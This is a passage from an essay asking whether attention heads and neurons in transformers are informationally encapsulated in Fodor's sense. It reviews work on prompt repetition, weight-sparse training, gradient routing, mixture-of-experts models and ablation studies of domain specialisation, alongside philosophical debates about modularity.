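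Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the gap between the two orders roughly in half, because tokens a model writes after the prompt can attend to all of it.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) went further and repeated the whole prompt. They tested seven commercial models of early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without letting them reason first. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never made them significantly worse. The most striking gain came on a test that gave a list of 50 names and then asked, "What's the 25th name?" Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21% of the time when the prompt appeared once and 97% when it appeared twice. Padding the prompt to the same length with full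 stops did not help. Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned before answering, since they often began by restating the question.

Rereading the text gets around the mask without violating it. On the first reading, the model processes each name without access to the question, and the resulting vectors never change. On the second reading, each name comes after the question, so the model can use the question when processing it. Because the same heads and neurons process both copies, the mask limits the information a component receives on one occasion but does not encapsulate the component itself. By contrast, the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal on a second look.

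### Training with few connections

If wiring alone does not close a component, perhaps training can. One approach is to give components very few connections.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand weights were nonzero. A zero weight is an exact barrier because nothing passes along that connection, whatever the prompt contains.

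They then chose 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one while the rest of the model was frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another in that layer is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as a key, to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's signal as a value, to copy the mark's type to the end of the text. The two neurons and the parts of the head involved have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

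This is close to what a defender of barriers would hope for, though 32 other connections link the same parts to other things. The results were less tidy for harder tasks. For example, the parts of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the model.

The bracket circuit also shows how little freezing the rest of a model can establish. A circuit that works while everything else is frozen doesn't need the rest, but the rest might still interfere with it when nothing is frozen. This circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that stray brackets would mislead it. They put unmatched brackets in a comment, which Python ignores, and the model closed a simple list as if it were nested. Very long lists diluted the average and caused the opposite mistake, which ordinary models of similar ability also made. The circuit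 took in brackets from anywhere in the context but did not use the fact that some were in a comment.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to be as efficient. They are easier to interpret, however. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse training limits only how many connections a component has, not what information they carry, so the few that remain could still form a path from the instructions to the component.

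### Choosing where a model learns something

Gradient routing gives researchers more control over where a model stores what it learns. During ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which the software uses to adjust every weight to reduce the error. In gradient routing, the researcher masks parts of the gradient depending on the example, so that texts about viruses, for instance, adjust only one small region of the model.

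Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and first tried it on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. When they trained a separate decoder on the second half alone, it could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Any component that read only that half would have had almost no information about which of the digits 0 to 4 the picture showed.

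In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream across 13 layers. Related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also aligned with that dimension, although they had not been routed. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California.

They also routed 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a larger model, then deleted those neurons. The model's error rose by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the rest of the model had come to rely on the deleted neurons. After the researchers briefly retrained the model on ordinary text, and then on two biology texts, its error remained 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. In another experiment, on children's stories, the method also made the model worse at the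 material it was meant to keep, and the damage increased as the researchers routed more text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and set aside one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. Training on biology articles adjusted only those parts. For some of the other articles, they switched those parts off so the rest of the model learned to work without them. The method needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

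In a smaller test of removing Spanish, their method also worked well with unlabelled text. After training with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and deletion of its Spanish region, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million Spanish tokens. Once part of a model specialises in Spanish, that part seems to absorb most of the new Spanish.

Later work has scaled up this approach. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds small feed-forward modules to each block and trains each module on one kind of data, so that removing a module takes away one ability and preserves the others. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier work.

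These are real barriers, but they restrict learning. Cloud and colleagues' masks act only on the gradients, and when the model runs, Shilov and colleagues' biology head can read anything in the stream that its matrices have learned to pick up. If the rest of the model still works after a region is deleted, the rest does not depend on that region, but encapsulation requires that the region not depend on the rest. So far, gradient routing has produced functional specialisation that engineers can choose in advance. Shilov and colleagues also expect that someone could get round the removal of biology by putting the missing facts in the prompt, because the method removes stored knowledge but does not stop the model from using facts supplied there.

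Someone trying to build an encapsulated component could combine these techniques. Gradient routing would control what the component stores, zero weights would restrict what it reads, and replacing normalisation with a constant would stop the gain from changing.

### Do the directions overlap too much?

Models seem to store more features than the stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This complicates the assumption, made so far, that components can write in directions that others ignore. A stream with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1 (about 84 degrees apart), a component that writes 5 along one also adds 0.5 to whatever reads the other.

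This weakens the case for barriers but does not defeat it. Training keeps some directions nearly clear when that is useful, despite the demand for space. For example, GPT-2's unembedding matrix ignores a dozen directions. Thresholds can also filter out small amounts of interference. A neuron that needs an input of 1 will not respond to 0.5, but three leaks of 0.5 add up to 1.5, which is enough to activate it. A component protected by a threshold could therefore be highly but not completely encapsulated, because the barrier may hold for nearly all ordinary text and fail for a prompt designed to get through it.

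Weight-sparse training reduces superposition, but Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several neurons that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks. They suggest that a little superposition may be good for a model.

A second problem would remain even if every direction were at a right angle to the others. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on sequences that mix several independent processes. The models represented the processes in separate subspaces, but the attention heads that updated those subspaces did not have to be divided in the same way. Training fixed only the heads' combined contribution, and one head could serve several processes.

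In language models, *Beyond Components* likewise finds several overlapping functions inside single heads, each along its own directions. Two functions that share a head also share its attention weights, so a context that changes where the head attends for one function also changes the information it retrieves for the other. This is a strong reason to doubt that whole heads are encapsulated. Smaller units, such as a few directions within a head, may still be, but experiments on particular functions are needed to test whether such units keep to separable subspaces.

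### Can more training remove the barrier?

Fodor's modules are fairly permanent, but training built these barriers, so more training can presumably take them down.

How easily this happens depends on the barrier. A common way to make a finished model forget a topic is to train it further to scramble its internal vectors for that topic. When Shilov and colleagues did this to a model that knew biology, 50 steps of retraining brought the knowledge back. When they instead confined biology to its own region of the model and then deleted that region, recovery took 350 steps, as many as for a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. The 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds of the amount in the original training data. By then the model was learning the subject again, so the result is better evidence of how thoroughly the knowledge had been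 removed than of how long a barrier between two working parts would last.

The objection also fails to distinguish changing the prompt from changing the weights. Prompts don't alter the weights, so if a head's matrices map a direction to zero, they do so for every prompt until someone retrains the model. Fodor's claim about the Müller-Lyer illusion similarly concerned present beliefs, not how vision develops. If training corresponds to development and a prompt to a present belief, a barrier that only retraining can remove could still meet Fodor's requirement. The comparison is weaker for a model that its developers keep updating, and whether a learned barrier is rigid enough depends on how one defines encapsulation. The causal mask and the order of the layers don't have this problem, because neither is stored in the weights that training adjusts.

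## The view that components are specialised but open

People who hold this view accept that training divides up the work inside a transformer, but doubt that it encapsulates any part. They think a transformer has modules in a loose sense, because some heads or neurons serve one kind of task much more than other kinds, but the context can still change what those parts do. Critics of Fodor developed this idea for human minds, keeping the word "module" while giving up encapsulation. Most research on modules in language models measures specialisation, so showing that the parts are open to the context takes other evidence.

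### Why some of Fodor's successors gave up encapsulation

Fodor limited modules to perception and language. Evolutionary psychologists wanted to extend them to many other abilities, including choosing food, recognising relatives and catching cheats. These abilities draw on a person's beliefs, and Fodor had argued that no encapsulated system could decide what to believe. Anyone who wanted modules in central thought therefore had to loosen Fodor's definition.

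The philosopher Peter Carruthers developed the best-known looser version. In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, he starts from the everyday sense of "modular". A buyer can get the tape deck of a modular hi-fi without the CD player, and can replace either without altering the other. A mind is modular in this sense if it has parts with distinct jobs and a person could lose one while keeping the rest.

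In that chapter, Carruthers still expected a module to process its inputs independently of most of the information stored elsewhere in the mind. In his 2006 book *The Architecture of the Mind*, he dropped encapsulation, speed and shallow outputs from the list of a module's features. Stokes and Bergeron quote his reason for dropping encapsulation in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*: a system designed for one subject may need to query systems that deal with others. For example, working out what another person is thinking may take many kinds of information. Carruthers also concludes in *Massively Modular Models of Mind* that modules "needn't be encapsulated". Wilson (2008) commented on the 2006 book in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*.

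Carruthers's chapter gives an example of a system that is open in one way and restricted in another. A simple animal has a module for deciding what to do. The module takes the animal's strongest desire, say for water, and searches for a belief about what would satisfy it, such as "if I go to the river, I will drink". If the animal can go to the river now, it goes. If not, the module searches for a belief about how to get there, and so on. After a fixed number of steps without success, it moves on to the next strongest desire.

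The module has to be able to take in any belief, because any belief might be useful to it. But it can do very little with beliefs beyond chaining "if" statements together, and cannot even join two of them with "and". Carruthers thinks this system plainly deserves to be called a module, though he does not think human decisions work so simply. By Fodor's standard it is not encapsulated, because it looks up beliefs from outside itself while running.

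Carruthers's requirement is weaker than Fodor's: a system must be unable to reach at least some outside information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "wide-scope" encapsulation and Fodor's version "narrow-scope" encapsulation. Every component of a standard language model meets the wide-scope requirement because of the causal mask and the order of the layers. That requirement therefore can't distinguish one component from another, so only the narrow-scope version is worth testing in a transformer.

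### What a system can reach and what it can process

Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), defined a module simply as a functionally specialised mechanism. They distinguished the information a system can access from the information it can process. Their example, borrowed from the psychologist Steven Pinker, is an internet search engine, which has access to the whole internet but does only one kind of thing with it.

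Barrett and Kurzban argue that any mechanism is encapsulated with respect to some kinds of information and not others. They illustrate this with experiments in which the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues offered people fudge moulded to look like faeces. People were reluctant to eat it although they knew it was fudge, so the knowledge does not seem to reach whatever produces the disgust. Two critics objected that most people would eat the fudge for a small payment. Barrett and Kurzban replied that the payment supports their interpretation, because nobody would need to be paid if the knowledge had removed the disgust.

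A claim that an attention head is encapsulated must therefore specify which information it is encapsulated from. For example, when a model continues "The keys to the cabinet", a head that helps the verb agree with its subject might ignore an instruction to use bad grammar but respond to an earlier sentence that introduces The Keys as a band.

The middle view and the view that training builds barriers disagree about cases in which outside information is relevant to a component's own task. Any specialised component ignores a great deal, and a head reads only a small part of the stream. It is unsurprising that a system for recognising faces ignores food prices, which are irrelevant to its task. The Müller-Lyer illusion is striking because the visual system ignores a measurement that bears directly on the length it is estimating. Barrett and Kurzban expect most systems beyond early perception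 to use such relevant information, because an animal does better if it can adjust its response to its hunger, its company and the risks around it.

### Enzymes and the residual stream

Fodor had another argument against a mind made entirely of modules. If one module handles triangles and another handles squares, something has to send each shape to the right module. That device must take in both kinds of shape, so it is less specialised than either module. However many specialised devices the mind contains, it seems to need a more general one to direct inputs to them.

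The anthropologist Clark Barrett answered this argument in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005) by comparing modules to enzymes. Many kinds of enzyme share the same pool of molecules in a cell. Each kind has a site that fits certain molecules. The enzyme binds a molecule that fits, changes it and releases the result into the pool, where a different enzyme may act on it. Nothing has to sort the molecules first. Enzymes can also attach chemical tags to a molecule that change how other enzymes treat it, so its processing may depend on what has already happened to it.

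Barrett wrote about minds more than a decade before transformers existed, but the residual stream closely resembles his pool. In an ordinary transformer, nothing sorts the stream's contents beforehand, and attention heads pick out what matches their queries, much as enzymes bind what fits. Early layers can also do something like tagging, as when one marks "keys" as singular because it is the name of a band.

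The comparison with enzymes fails in several ways. An enzyme uses up the molecule it acts on, whereas reading from the residual stream removes nothing. Molecules in a cell stay separate, but a transformer adds everything at a position into one vector, so different pieces of information can interfere. A head must always attend to something, because its attention weights sum to one, while an enzyme with nothing to bind does nothing. An enzyme can also act whenever its molecule is present, but a layer processes each token only once.

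The enzyme analogy also shows why parts that share a pool need not all be open. An enzyme drifts among countless molecules and is unaffected by nearly all of them. Tags make Barrett's system sensitive to context, but a particular enzyme could be unaffected by those too. The analogy explains how a transformer's specialised parts could work without a sorter, but researchers still have to test each part to learn which tags affect it.

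### Models that do have a router

Some transformers contain the kind of sorter that Barrett wanted to avoid. In a mixture-of-experts model, designers replace the single feed-forward layer in a block with several, called experts. A small router chooses a few experts for each token, and only those run. The main aim is efficiency, because the model can have many more weights than it uses on any one token.

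In a common design, the router multiplies the stream vector x at a token by a learned matrix R and turns the results into weights:

p = softmax(Rx)

The token then goes to the experts with the highest weights. Attention comes before routing in each block, so routing can depend on context even in the first block. The word "bank" could go to one expert in a passage about rivers and to another in a passage about money.

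A trained router may not use this information. It could respond almost entirely to the token's identity and send "bank" to the same experts in both passages. The experts still would not be encapsulated, because they read a vector that carries the context. Context may also change which expert runs without changing what that expert does. This possibility resembles Pylyshyn's view that beliefs can direct attention without altering early vision.

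Designers can also choose what the experts specialise in. AlKhamissi and colleagues modelled the experts in their Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners on the brain's division of labour. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kept the model's performance on reasoning and made the model easier to interpret and steer. But the ability to steer a model through its experts concerns what each expert contributes, and an expert could make a distinct contribution while using information from anywhere in the context.

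### Specialisation that nobody designed

Han and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether specialisation also appears in ordinary models, which have no experts or router. Neuroscientists have found that the human brain uses largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and logic), reasoning about other people and reasoning about physical objects. Han and colleagues collected 46 tasks across these four domains and looked for the neurons each task depends on in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

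Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which changes the correct answer. One pair asks for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. In another, somebody either takes credit for a colleague's work or helps with a flat tyre, and the model has to say which emotion follows. For every neuron, the researchers then estimated

importance ≈ (change in the neuron's activity) × (sensitivity of the answer to that neuron)

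If a neuron's activity differs by 3 between the two problems, and each unit of activity shifts the model's preference between the answers by 0.1, its estimated importance is 0.3. This method, called attribution patching, approximates the result of activation patching for all neurons at once, which makes it practical for very large models.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the most important 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two sets of 1,000 neurons share about 229 neurons at 12.9% overlap and about 58 at 3.0%. Two sets of that size picked at random would share about one. So the domains are largely separate, but they still share far more neurons than expected by chance.

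Attribution patching only estimates a neuron's effect, so the researchers also ran ablations. They replaced the activity of the top neurons for one task with values from the altered version of the problem, then measured how much the model's accuracy fell on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5% when they were in different domains. The size of the effect varied a good deal between domains.

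| Domain of the ablated neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The models made the expected kinds of errors. Models without the neurons for language tasks made grammatical mistakes but mostly kept their ability to reason, while those without the neurons for physical reasoning reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

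The divisions among kinds of reasoning seem to depend on being able to do the tasks, not just on the vocabulary that tasks in a domain share, such as people and feelings in social problems or materials in physical ones. GPT-2 represents the meanings of these words but cannot do the reasoning tasks, and its neurons showed only a split between language and everything else. Some of the overlap within domains is less surprising, because the formal tasks include the same sums in digits and in words. However, different types of task in one domain, such as mathematics and computer code, also shared more neurons than tasks from different domains.

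Han and colleagues suggest that models specialise to avoid interference. Near the end of a detective novel, predicting the next word may take logic to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning to work out a motive and physical reasoning to decide whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons did all of this, the different kinds of information might interfere with each other, and learning more about one domain might damage what the model had learned about another. On this explanation, the specialised parts still have to exchange information to predict the word, which fits the middle view better than the view that they are sealed modules.

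Their method cannot show how far that exchange goes. A neuron scores zero if its activity is the same in both versions of a problem, so every neuron they selected responds to some detail in the text that matters for the answer. Even an encapsulated module would do that, because the detail is part of its input. They never kept the sum the same and added other information, such as a note that the plus sign means "subtract" today. If the neurons for addition responded to the note, that would be evidence that those neurons are open.

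### Grammar tasks that share few connections

An earlier study of smaller models found a less clear division. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) examined five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of its tasks concerned the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" or giving the plural of an invented word. The other tasks used language for another purpose, such as naming a capital city or tracking which box contains an apple.

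For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuits are made of connections between components, so two circuits can include the same head but connect it differently. The median overlap between circuits for grammar tasks was 0.15, compared with 0.11 between grammar tasks and the others. If models had a single system for grammar, the grammar circuits should have had much more in common. Only very similar tasks had circuits that overlapped much, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country that a capital belongs to, which had an overlap of 0.43.

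The researchers then ran the circuit for one task on a different task. They scored the result with a measure called faithfulness:

F = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(full) − m(corrupted))

Here m is how strongly the model's output favours the right answer. The corrupted run uses an input altered so that a different answer is right, for example by replacing "keys" with "key". Suppose the right answer is "are", and m is 0.8 for the full model, −0.8 for the corrupted run and 0.4 for the circuit alone. Then F is 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75, so the circuit has recovered three-quarters of the difference between the corrupted run and the full model.

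On this measure, circuits transferred better within each group of tasks than between the groups. The median score was 0.11 when a grammar circuit ran on another grammar task and 0.14 when both tasks were of the other kind, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when the tasks came from different groups. Clustering the tasks by these scores put all the grammar tasks together. Grammar tasks may therefore share some mechanisms even though their circuits have few connections in common. The transfer is still weak, since a score of 0.11 means that a circuit recovers only about a tenth of the full model's performance.

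Hanna and colleagues also found that every feed-forward layer belonged to every circuit. This is compatible with Han and colleagues' results, because two tasks can use the same layer but different neurons within it. The disagreement about overlap within a domain is harder to explain. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with individual neurons, the overlap was low nearly everywhere. But Han and colleagues used much larger models, looked only at the top 0.1% of neurons and included more tasks that closely resemble one another. It isn't clear which of these differences produced the larger overlap.

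Of these experiments, the circuit test comes closest to testing for encapsulation. It runs the circuit for "The keys to the cabinet" while every connection outside the circuit carries values from the version with "key". The circuit still receives some of those misleading values, and the model still prefers "are" most of the time. But the researchers chose the circuit's connections because they mattered for this contrast, so it is unsurprising that the other connections rarely changed the answer. An instruction to use bad grammar, or a sentence about a band called The Keys, might affect the answer through connections that the contrast between "key" and "keys" did not reveal.

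### Separate neurons for languages but not for school subjects

How specialised a model looks also depends on how one divides its tasks. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, compared two divisions in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One used four groups of academic subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, elementary science, and the humanities and social sciences. The other used English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

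The researchers calculated the share of each neuron's average activity that came from each domain. With four domains, a neuron that is equally active for all of them has a 25% share for each. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models exceeded the researchers' threshold of 60% for an academic subject. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons did, depending on the model.

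They then set the 2% of neurons most selective for a domain to zero and measured the damage, subtracting the damage from removing the same number of random neurons. For languages and code, almost all of the damage was to the matching domain. In Mistral-7B, removing the Chinese neurons increased the error on Chinese text by 8.58 nats per token, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 5,000. The error on English rose by only 0.013 nats per token, which lowered that probability by about 1%.

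Hanna and colleagues criticise setting neurons to zero because neurons are seldom at zero in normal use, so later layers may fail only because they receive values that did not occur in training. They also warn that a few neurons with unusually high activity can make almost any ablation look important. Armstrong and colleagues reduced both problems by leaving out the most active 0.1% of neurons and comparing each result with the effect of removing randomly chosen neurons. A general malfunction would also be unlikely to ruin a model's performance in Chinese while leaving its English intact.

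The pattern was much weaker for academic subjects. The researchers describe it as flat, which is a slight overstatement, since removing a subject's neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject, depending on the model, and by 3 to 8 points on the others. Yet a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the models' internal activity more than 85% of the time, so a model can represent a distinction clearly without reserving neurons for it.

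Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese, English and code mostly use different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts the same neurons and leaves those used for English largely unchanged. Questions about biology and physics share most of their words and grammar. They conclude that separate sets of neurons form only where the training data is already separate at the level of tokens. Han and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this, because their social and physical problems are both in English but still depend on different neurons. The results may differ because academic subjects are a poor guide to what a model has to compute. A biology question may require arithmetic, and a history question may require working out somebody's motives. The studies also selected neurons differently, one by how active they are and the other by their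 estimated effect on the answer.

Removing the neurons for code reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, even though the problems are in English. Removing the neurons for English had a consistently smaller effect. A researcher who had tested the code neurons only on English prose and computer code would have concluded that they were for programming. Specialisation is relative to the tasks compared, and a neuron can respond to inputs outside its preferred domain.

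### Modules that cut across neurons

Every result so far that depends on single neurons could underestimate specialisation. Suppose a network stores two quantities, a and b, in two neurons, with a + b in one and a − b in the other. If a is 3 and b is 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. Removing either neuron damages both quantities, so neither neuron looks specialised. But the neurons' sum depends only on a, and their difference depends only on b. Setting the sum to zero and keeping the difference changes the neurons' values to 1 and −1, which removes all information about a and leaves b intact.

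Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for hidden divisions of this kind. They looked for a matrix Q that turns a network's activity h into new coordinates,

z = Qh

with one block of coordinates for each of two functions and a third for everything else. They compared three kinds of matrix. The strictest only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds only if each function has neurons of its own. The next allows rotations, which would be enough for the example with a and b. The loosest allows almost any reversible linear transformation, including ones in which the directions for the two functions are not at right angles.

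The strongest evidence comes from recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input one step at a time. The researchers trained them on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology and focused on two with nothing in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They then ablated the block for one task and checked whether the network could still do the other. They scored how selective the damage was in both directions, where zero means no selective effect. In networks whose neurons use the tanh function, the score was 0.00 when they ablated individual neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after the loosest kind of transformation. Earlier researchers had looked at single neurons and concluded that such networks were not modular.

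The evidence is weaker for language models. Saha and colleagues tested these models by retrieval and did not remove anything, although the paper's abstract describes syntax and semantics as separating "under subspace ablation". They trained the transformation on pairs of sentences that were either paraphrases or had the same grammatical structure but different words. Then, for new sentences, they checked which other sentences were closest in each block of coordinates.

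Retrieval separated syntax from meaning fairly well. The researchers measured how much better the syntax block was than the meaning block at finding sentences with the same structure, as a proportion of the syntax block's accuracy. In one small model, this advantage was 0.33 when they only reordered neurons, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with the loosest transformation. The corresponding figures for meaning were 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66. The researchers acknowledge that part of the success with meaning may come from words that a sentence shares with its paraphrase, but sentences with the same structure had few words in common.

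This shows that someone outside the model can separate information about structure from information about meaning, but not that the model's own components do so. A head could read from both blocks, or the model could leave one of them unused, as with the "inert" representations of word grids that Lepori and colleagues described. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Saha and colleagues call behavioural tests a natural next step for the vision and language models. In a language model, that might mean removing the block for meaning and checking whether verbs still agree with their subjects. Even if they did, encapsulation would remain an open question, because information about meaning might still affect agreement when present, even if it isn't necessary for it.

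### Mattering for a task without ignoring everything else

A component can be specialised or encapsulated without being both. A tokeniser is encapsulated because it ignores everything a passage means, but it is not specialised, since it serves every task the model performs. A search engine is specialised but not encapsulated, because it can draw on the whole internet. Finding that a component is specialised therefore does not make it much more likely to be encapsulated.

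The ablation studies measure which tasks suffer when a component stops working. To test for encapsulation, a researcher has to leave the component working and change information elsewhere that ought to affect it. Small effects across domains are easily mistaken for encapsulation. Removing the neurons for social reasoning may leave arithmetic unharmed simply because the arithmetic problems do not involve people, so social information would be of no use to the neurons for arithmetic even if they were completely open to it.

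Stokes and Bergeron raise a related problem for psychologists who believe in modules but don't think they are encapsulated. Some people with brain damage can recognise objects but not faces, and others can recognise faces but not objects. Psychologists often infer that each ability has its own module, and that each group has damage to a different one. But if both modules rely on information from other systems, damage to those systems could produce the same pattern with both modules intact. Giving up encapsulation therefore weakens one of the main reasons for believing in modules. Stokes and Bergeron prefer to speak of functionally independent systems, which they identify by how the systems work rather than by what people use them for.

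The problem is less severe in a transformer, because the researcher knows exactly which neurons were removed, but it doesn't disappear. The neurons that Han and colleagues ablated for physical reasoning might do the reasoning themselves, or they might only supply facts about materials to other neurons that do it, and accuracy would fall in either case.

Problems that combine domains could help test whether the specialised parts are open. Suppose that Ali, who always doubles his numbers when he boasts, says that he caught 12 fish, and the model has to add the true number to his sister's 5. Reaching the answer, 11, takes both an understanding of Ali and a sum. A correct answer would not show whether the parts are open, because the model might first work out that Ali caught 6 and then pass 6 and 5 to an encapsulated addition module, which would receive no information about his boasting. An open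 module might respond to the boasting while it was adding. Telling the two apart would require recording the activity of the module's neurons both for this story and for a version that gives the true number without the boast.

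## What would count as encapsulation in a transformer

Experiments can't settle whether an attention head is encapsulated until researchers agree on what the head "cannot" use and what lies "outside" it. Suppose a head helps verbs agree with their subjects, and no instruction that anyone has tried changes what it does. One researcher might call the head encapsulated, while another might object that an untested instruction could still change it. Even if an instruction did change what the head does, they could disagree about whether the instruction is outside information or just part of the text the head processes.

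### Access and use

Some defenders of modules argued that the mind must consist of encapsulated systems, because a process that could draw on everything a person knows would take too long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Samuels replied that such a process would take too long only if it searched all of that knowledge, and a system may have access to far more than it consults.

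Carruthers (2008), in *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva*, a Spanish translation of a paper on simple rules of thumb, describes a system of this kind. A person asked which of two German cities is larger checks whatever they believe has best predicted size in the past, such as having a football team in the top division. If only one city has such a team, they choose it and stop. If not, they try the next-best predictor. The search is short, but it can draw on any of the person's beliefs. Someone who thinks that crime predicts size, for example, will look up crime rates. Carruthers concludes that the argument from speed does not support encapsulation in Fodor's sense.

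Brooke-Wilson (2023), in *How Is Perception Tractable?*, goes further and denies that there is any compelling reason to think encapsulation helps explain perception's speed. Perception faces much deeper computational problems than accessing information, and these may make the resources needed for access irrelevant. Murillo Vargas, in *SSPP 2025*, explains that the resources a computation needs depend on how much information goes in and how steeply the requirement rises as more is added. Encapsulation reduces only the amount of information.

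Limiting the size of a module's database does not always make its computation feasible, as an example that Carruthers uses for another purpose shows. Using a truth table to check whether 138 beliefs are consistent takes 2^138 rows. A machine that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in 20 billion years. A module with only those 138 beliefs in its database would have the same problem if it used this method, whereas a quick look at each of a million items might take very little time.

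The argument from speed is even weaker for a transformer. In an ordinary model, a head does the same amount of computation whether its matrices preserve an instruction or discard it, because it scores every earlier token and multiplies by matrices of the same size in both cases. Training might still lead a head to discard the instruction for another reason, such as avoiding interference, but the head's speed is not evidence either way.

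Samuels's point also helps classify a head that could use an instruction but never does. Two heads might both ignore an instruction to use bad grammar in 10,000 test prompts. The first head's matrices discard the instruction completely. The second head's matrices preserve it, but its queries match other tokens much better, so the instruction gets an attention weight of only 0.001. If the scores stayed the same, a prompt that repeated the instruction a thousand times would give it about half of the second head's attention. That head is not encapsulated, because it has access to the instruction even though it rarely uses it. Researchers could not distinguish the two heads with ordinary prompts and would have to inspect the model's weights or search for unusual prompts.

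This answer covers every possible context, with the model's weights held fixed. If we also held fixed the attention weights for a particular text, we could call the second head encapsulated while it processes that text. But that pattern of attention might not recur with other texts, as the model's weights do. Carruthers considers a similar proposal about conversation. Listeners interpret a remark using whatever is salient or recently mentioned, so one could say that they form a temporary module closed to everything else they know. He accepts that this works in a sense but calls the victory pyrrhic, because a module that depends on the exact course of one conversation may exist only once in the history of the universe, and a science needs kinds that recur.

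### What is a component's own input?

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the lines reach the visual system through the eyes, while the person already knows that they are equal in length. A language model receives instructions, facts and stimuli all as tokens in one text. A token's format doesn't show whether it is something to process or background information about how to process it.

A definition of encapsulation has to count some, but not all, of what a component reads as its input. A head's output depends only on its weights and what it reads, so if everything it reads counts as input, fixing the input fixes the output. By that standard, every head and neuron is encapsulated, and so is an internet search engine. If nothing counts as input, any response to the text violates encapsulation, so only components that respond to nothing are encapsulated.

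Carruthers found it surprisingly hard to draw this line for the mind. He thinks the line is clear for a perceptual module, whose input is whatever comes from the senses, but he rejects four proposals for drawing it in systems deeper in the mind, which can take beliefs as inputs.

One proposal defines a system's input as whatever switches the system on. Carruthers objects that a system, once running, may retrieve information from other systems, which would then have to count as part of its own database. The proposal also wouldn't help with a transformer, because every head runs at every token and nothing switches it on.

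One could instead define a system's database as a store that no other system can read, though Carruthers sees no reason why several modules couldn't share a memory. An attention head has its own store, its weights, so this part of the problem is easier for transformers than for minds. But we still have to decide which information in the residual stream counts as the head's input and which counts as outside information.

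He also considers treating anything a system must consult as part of its database. But his module for deciding what to do may need to look up almost any belief, so its database would include nearly every belief. Likewise, an attention head has to compute a score for every earlier token, so its database would include the whole context.

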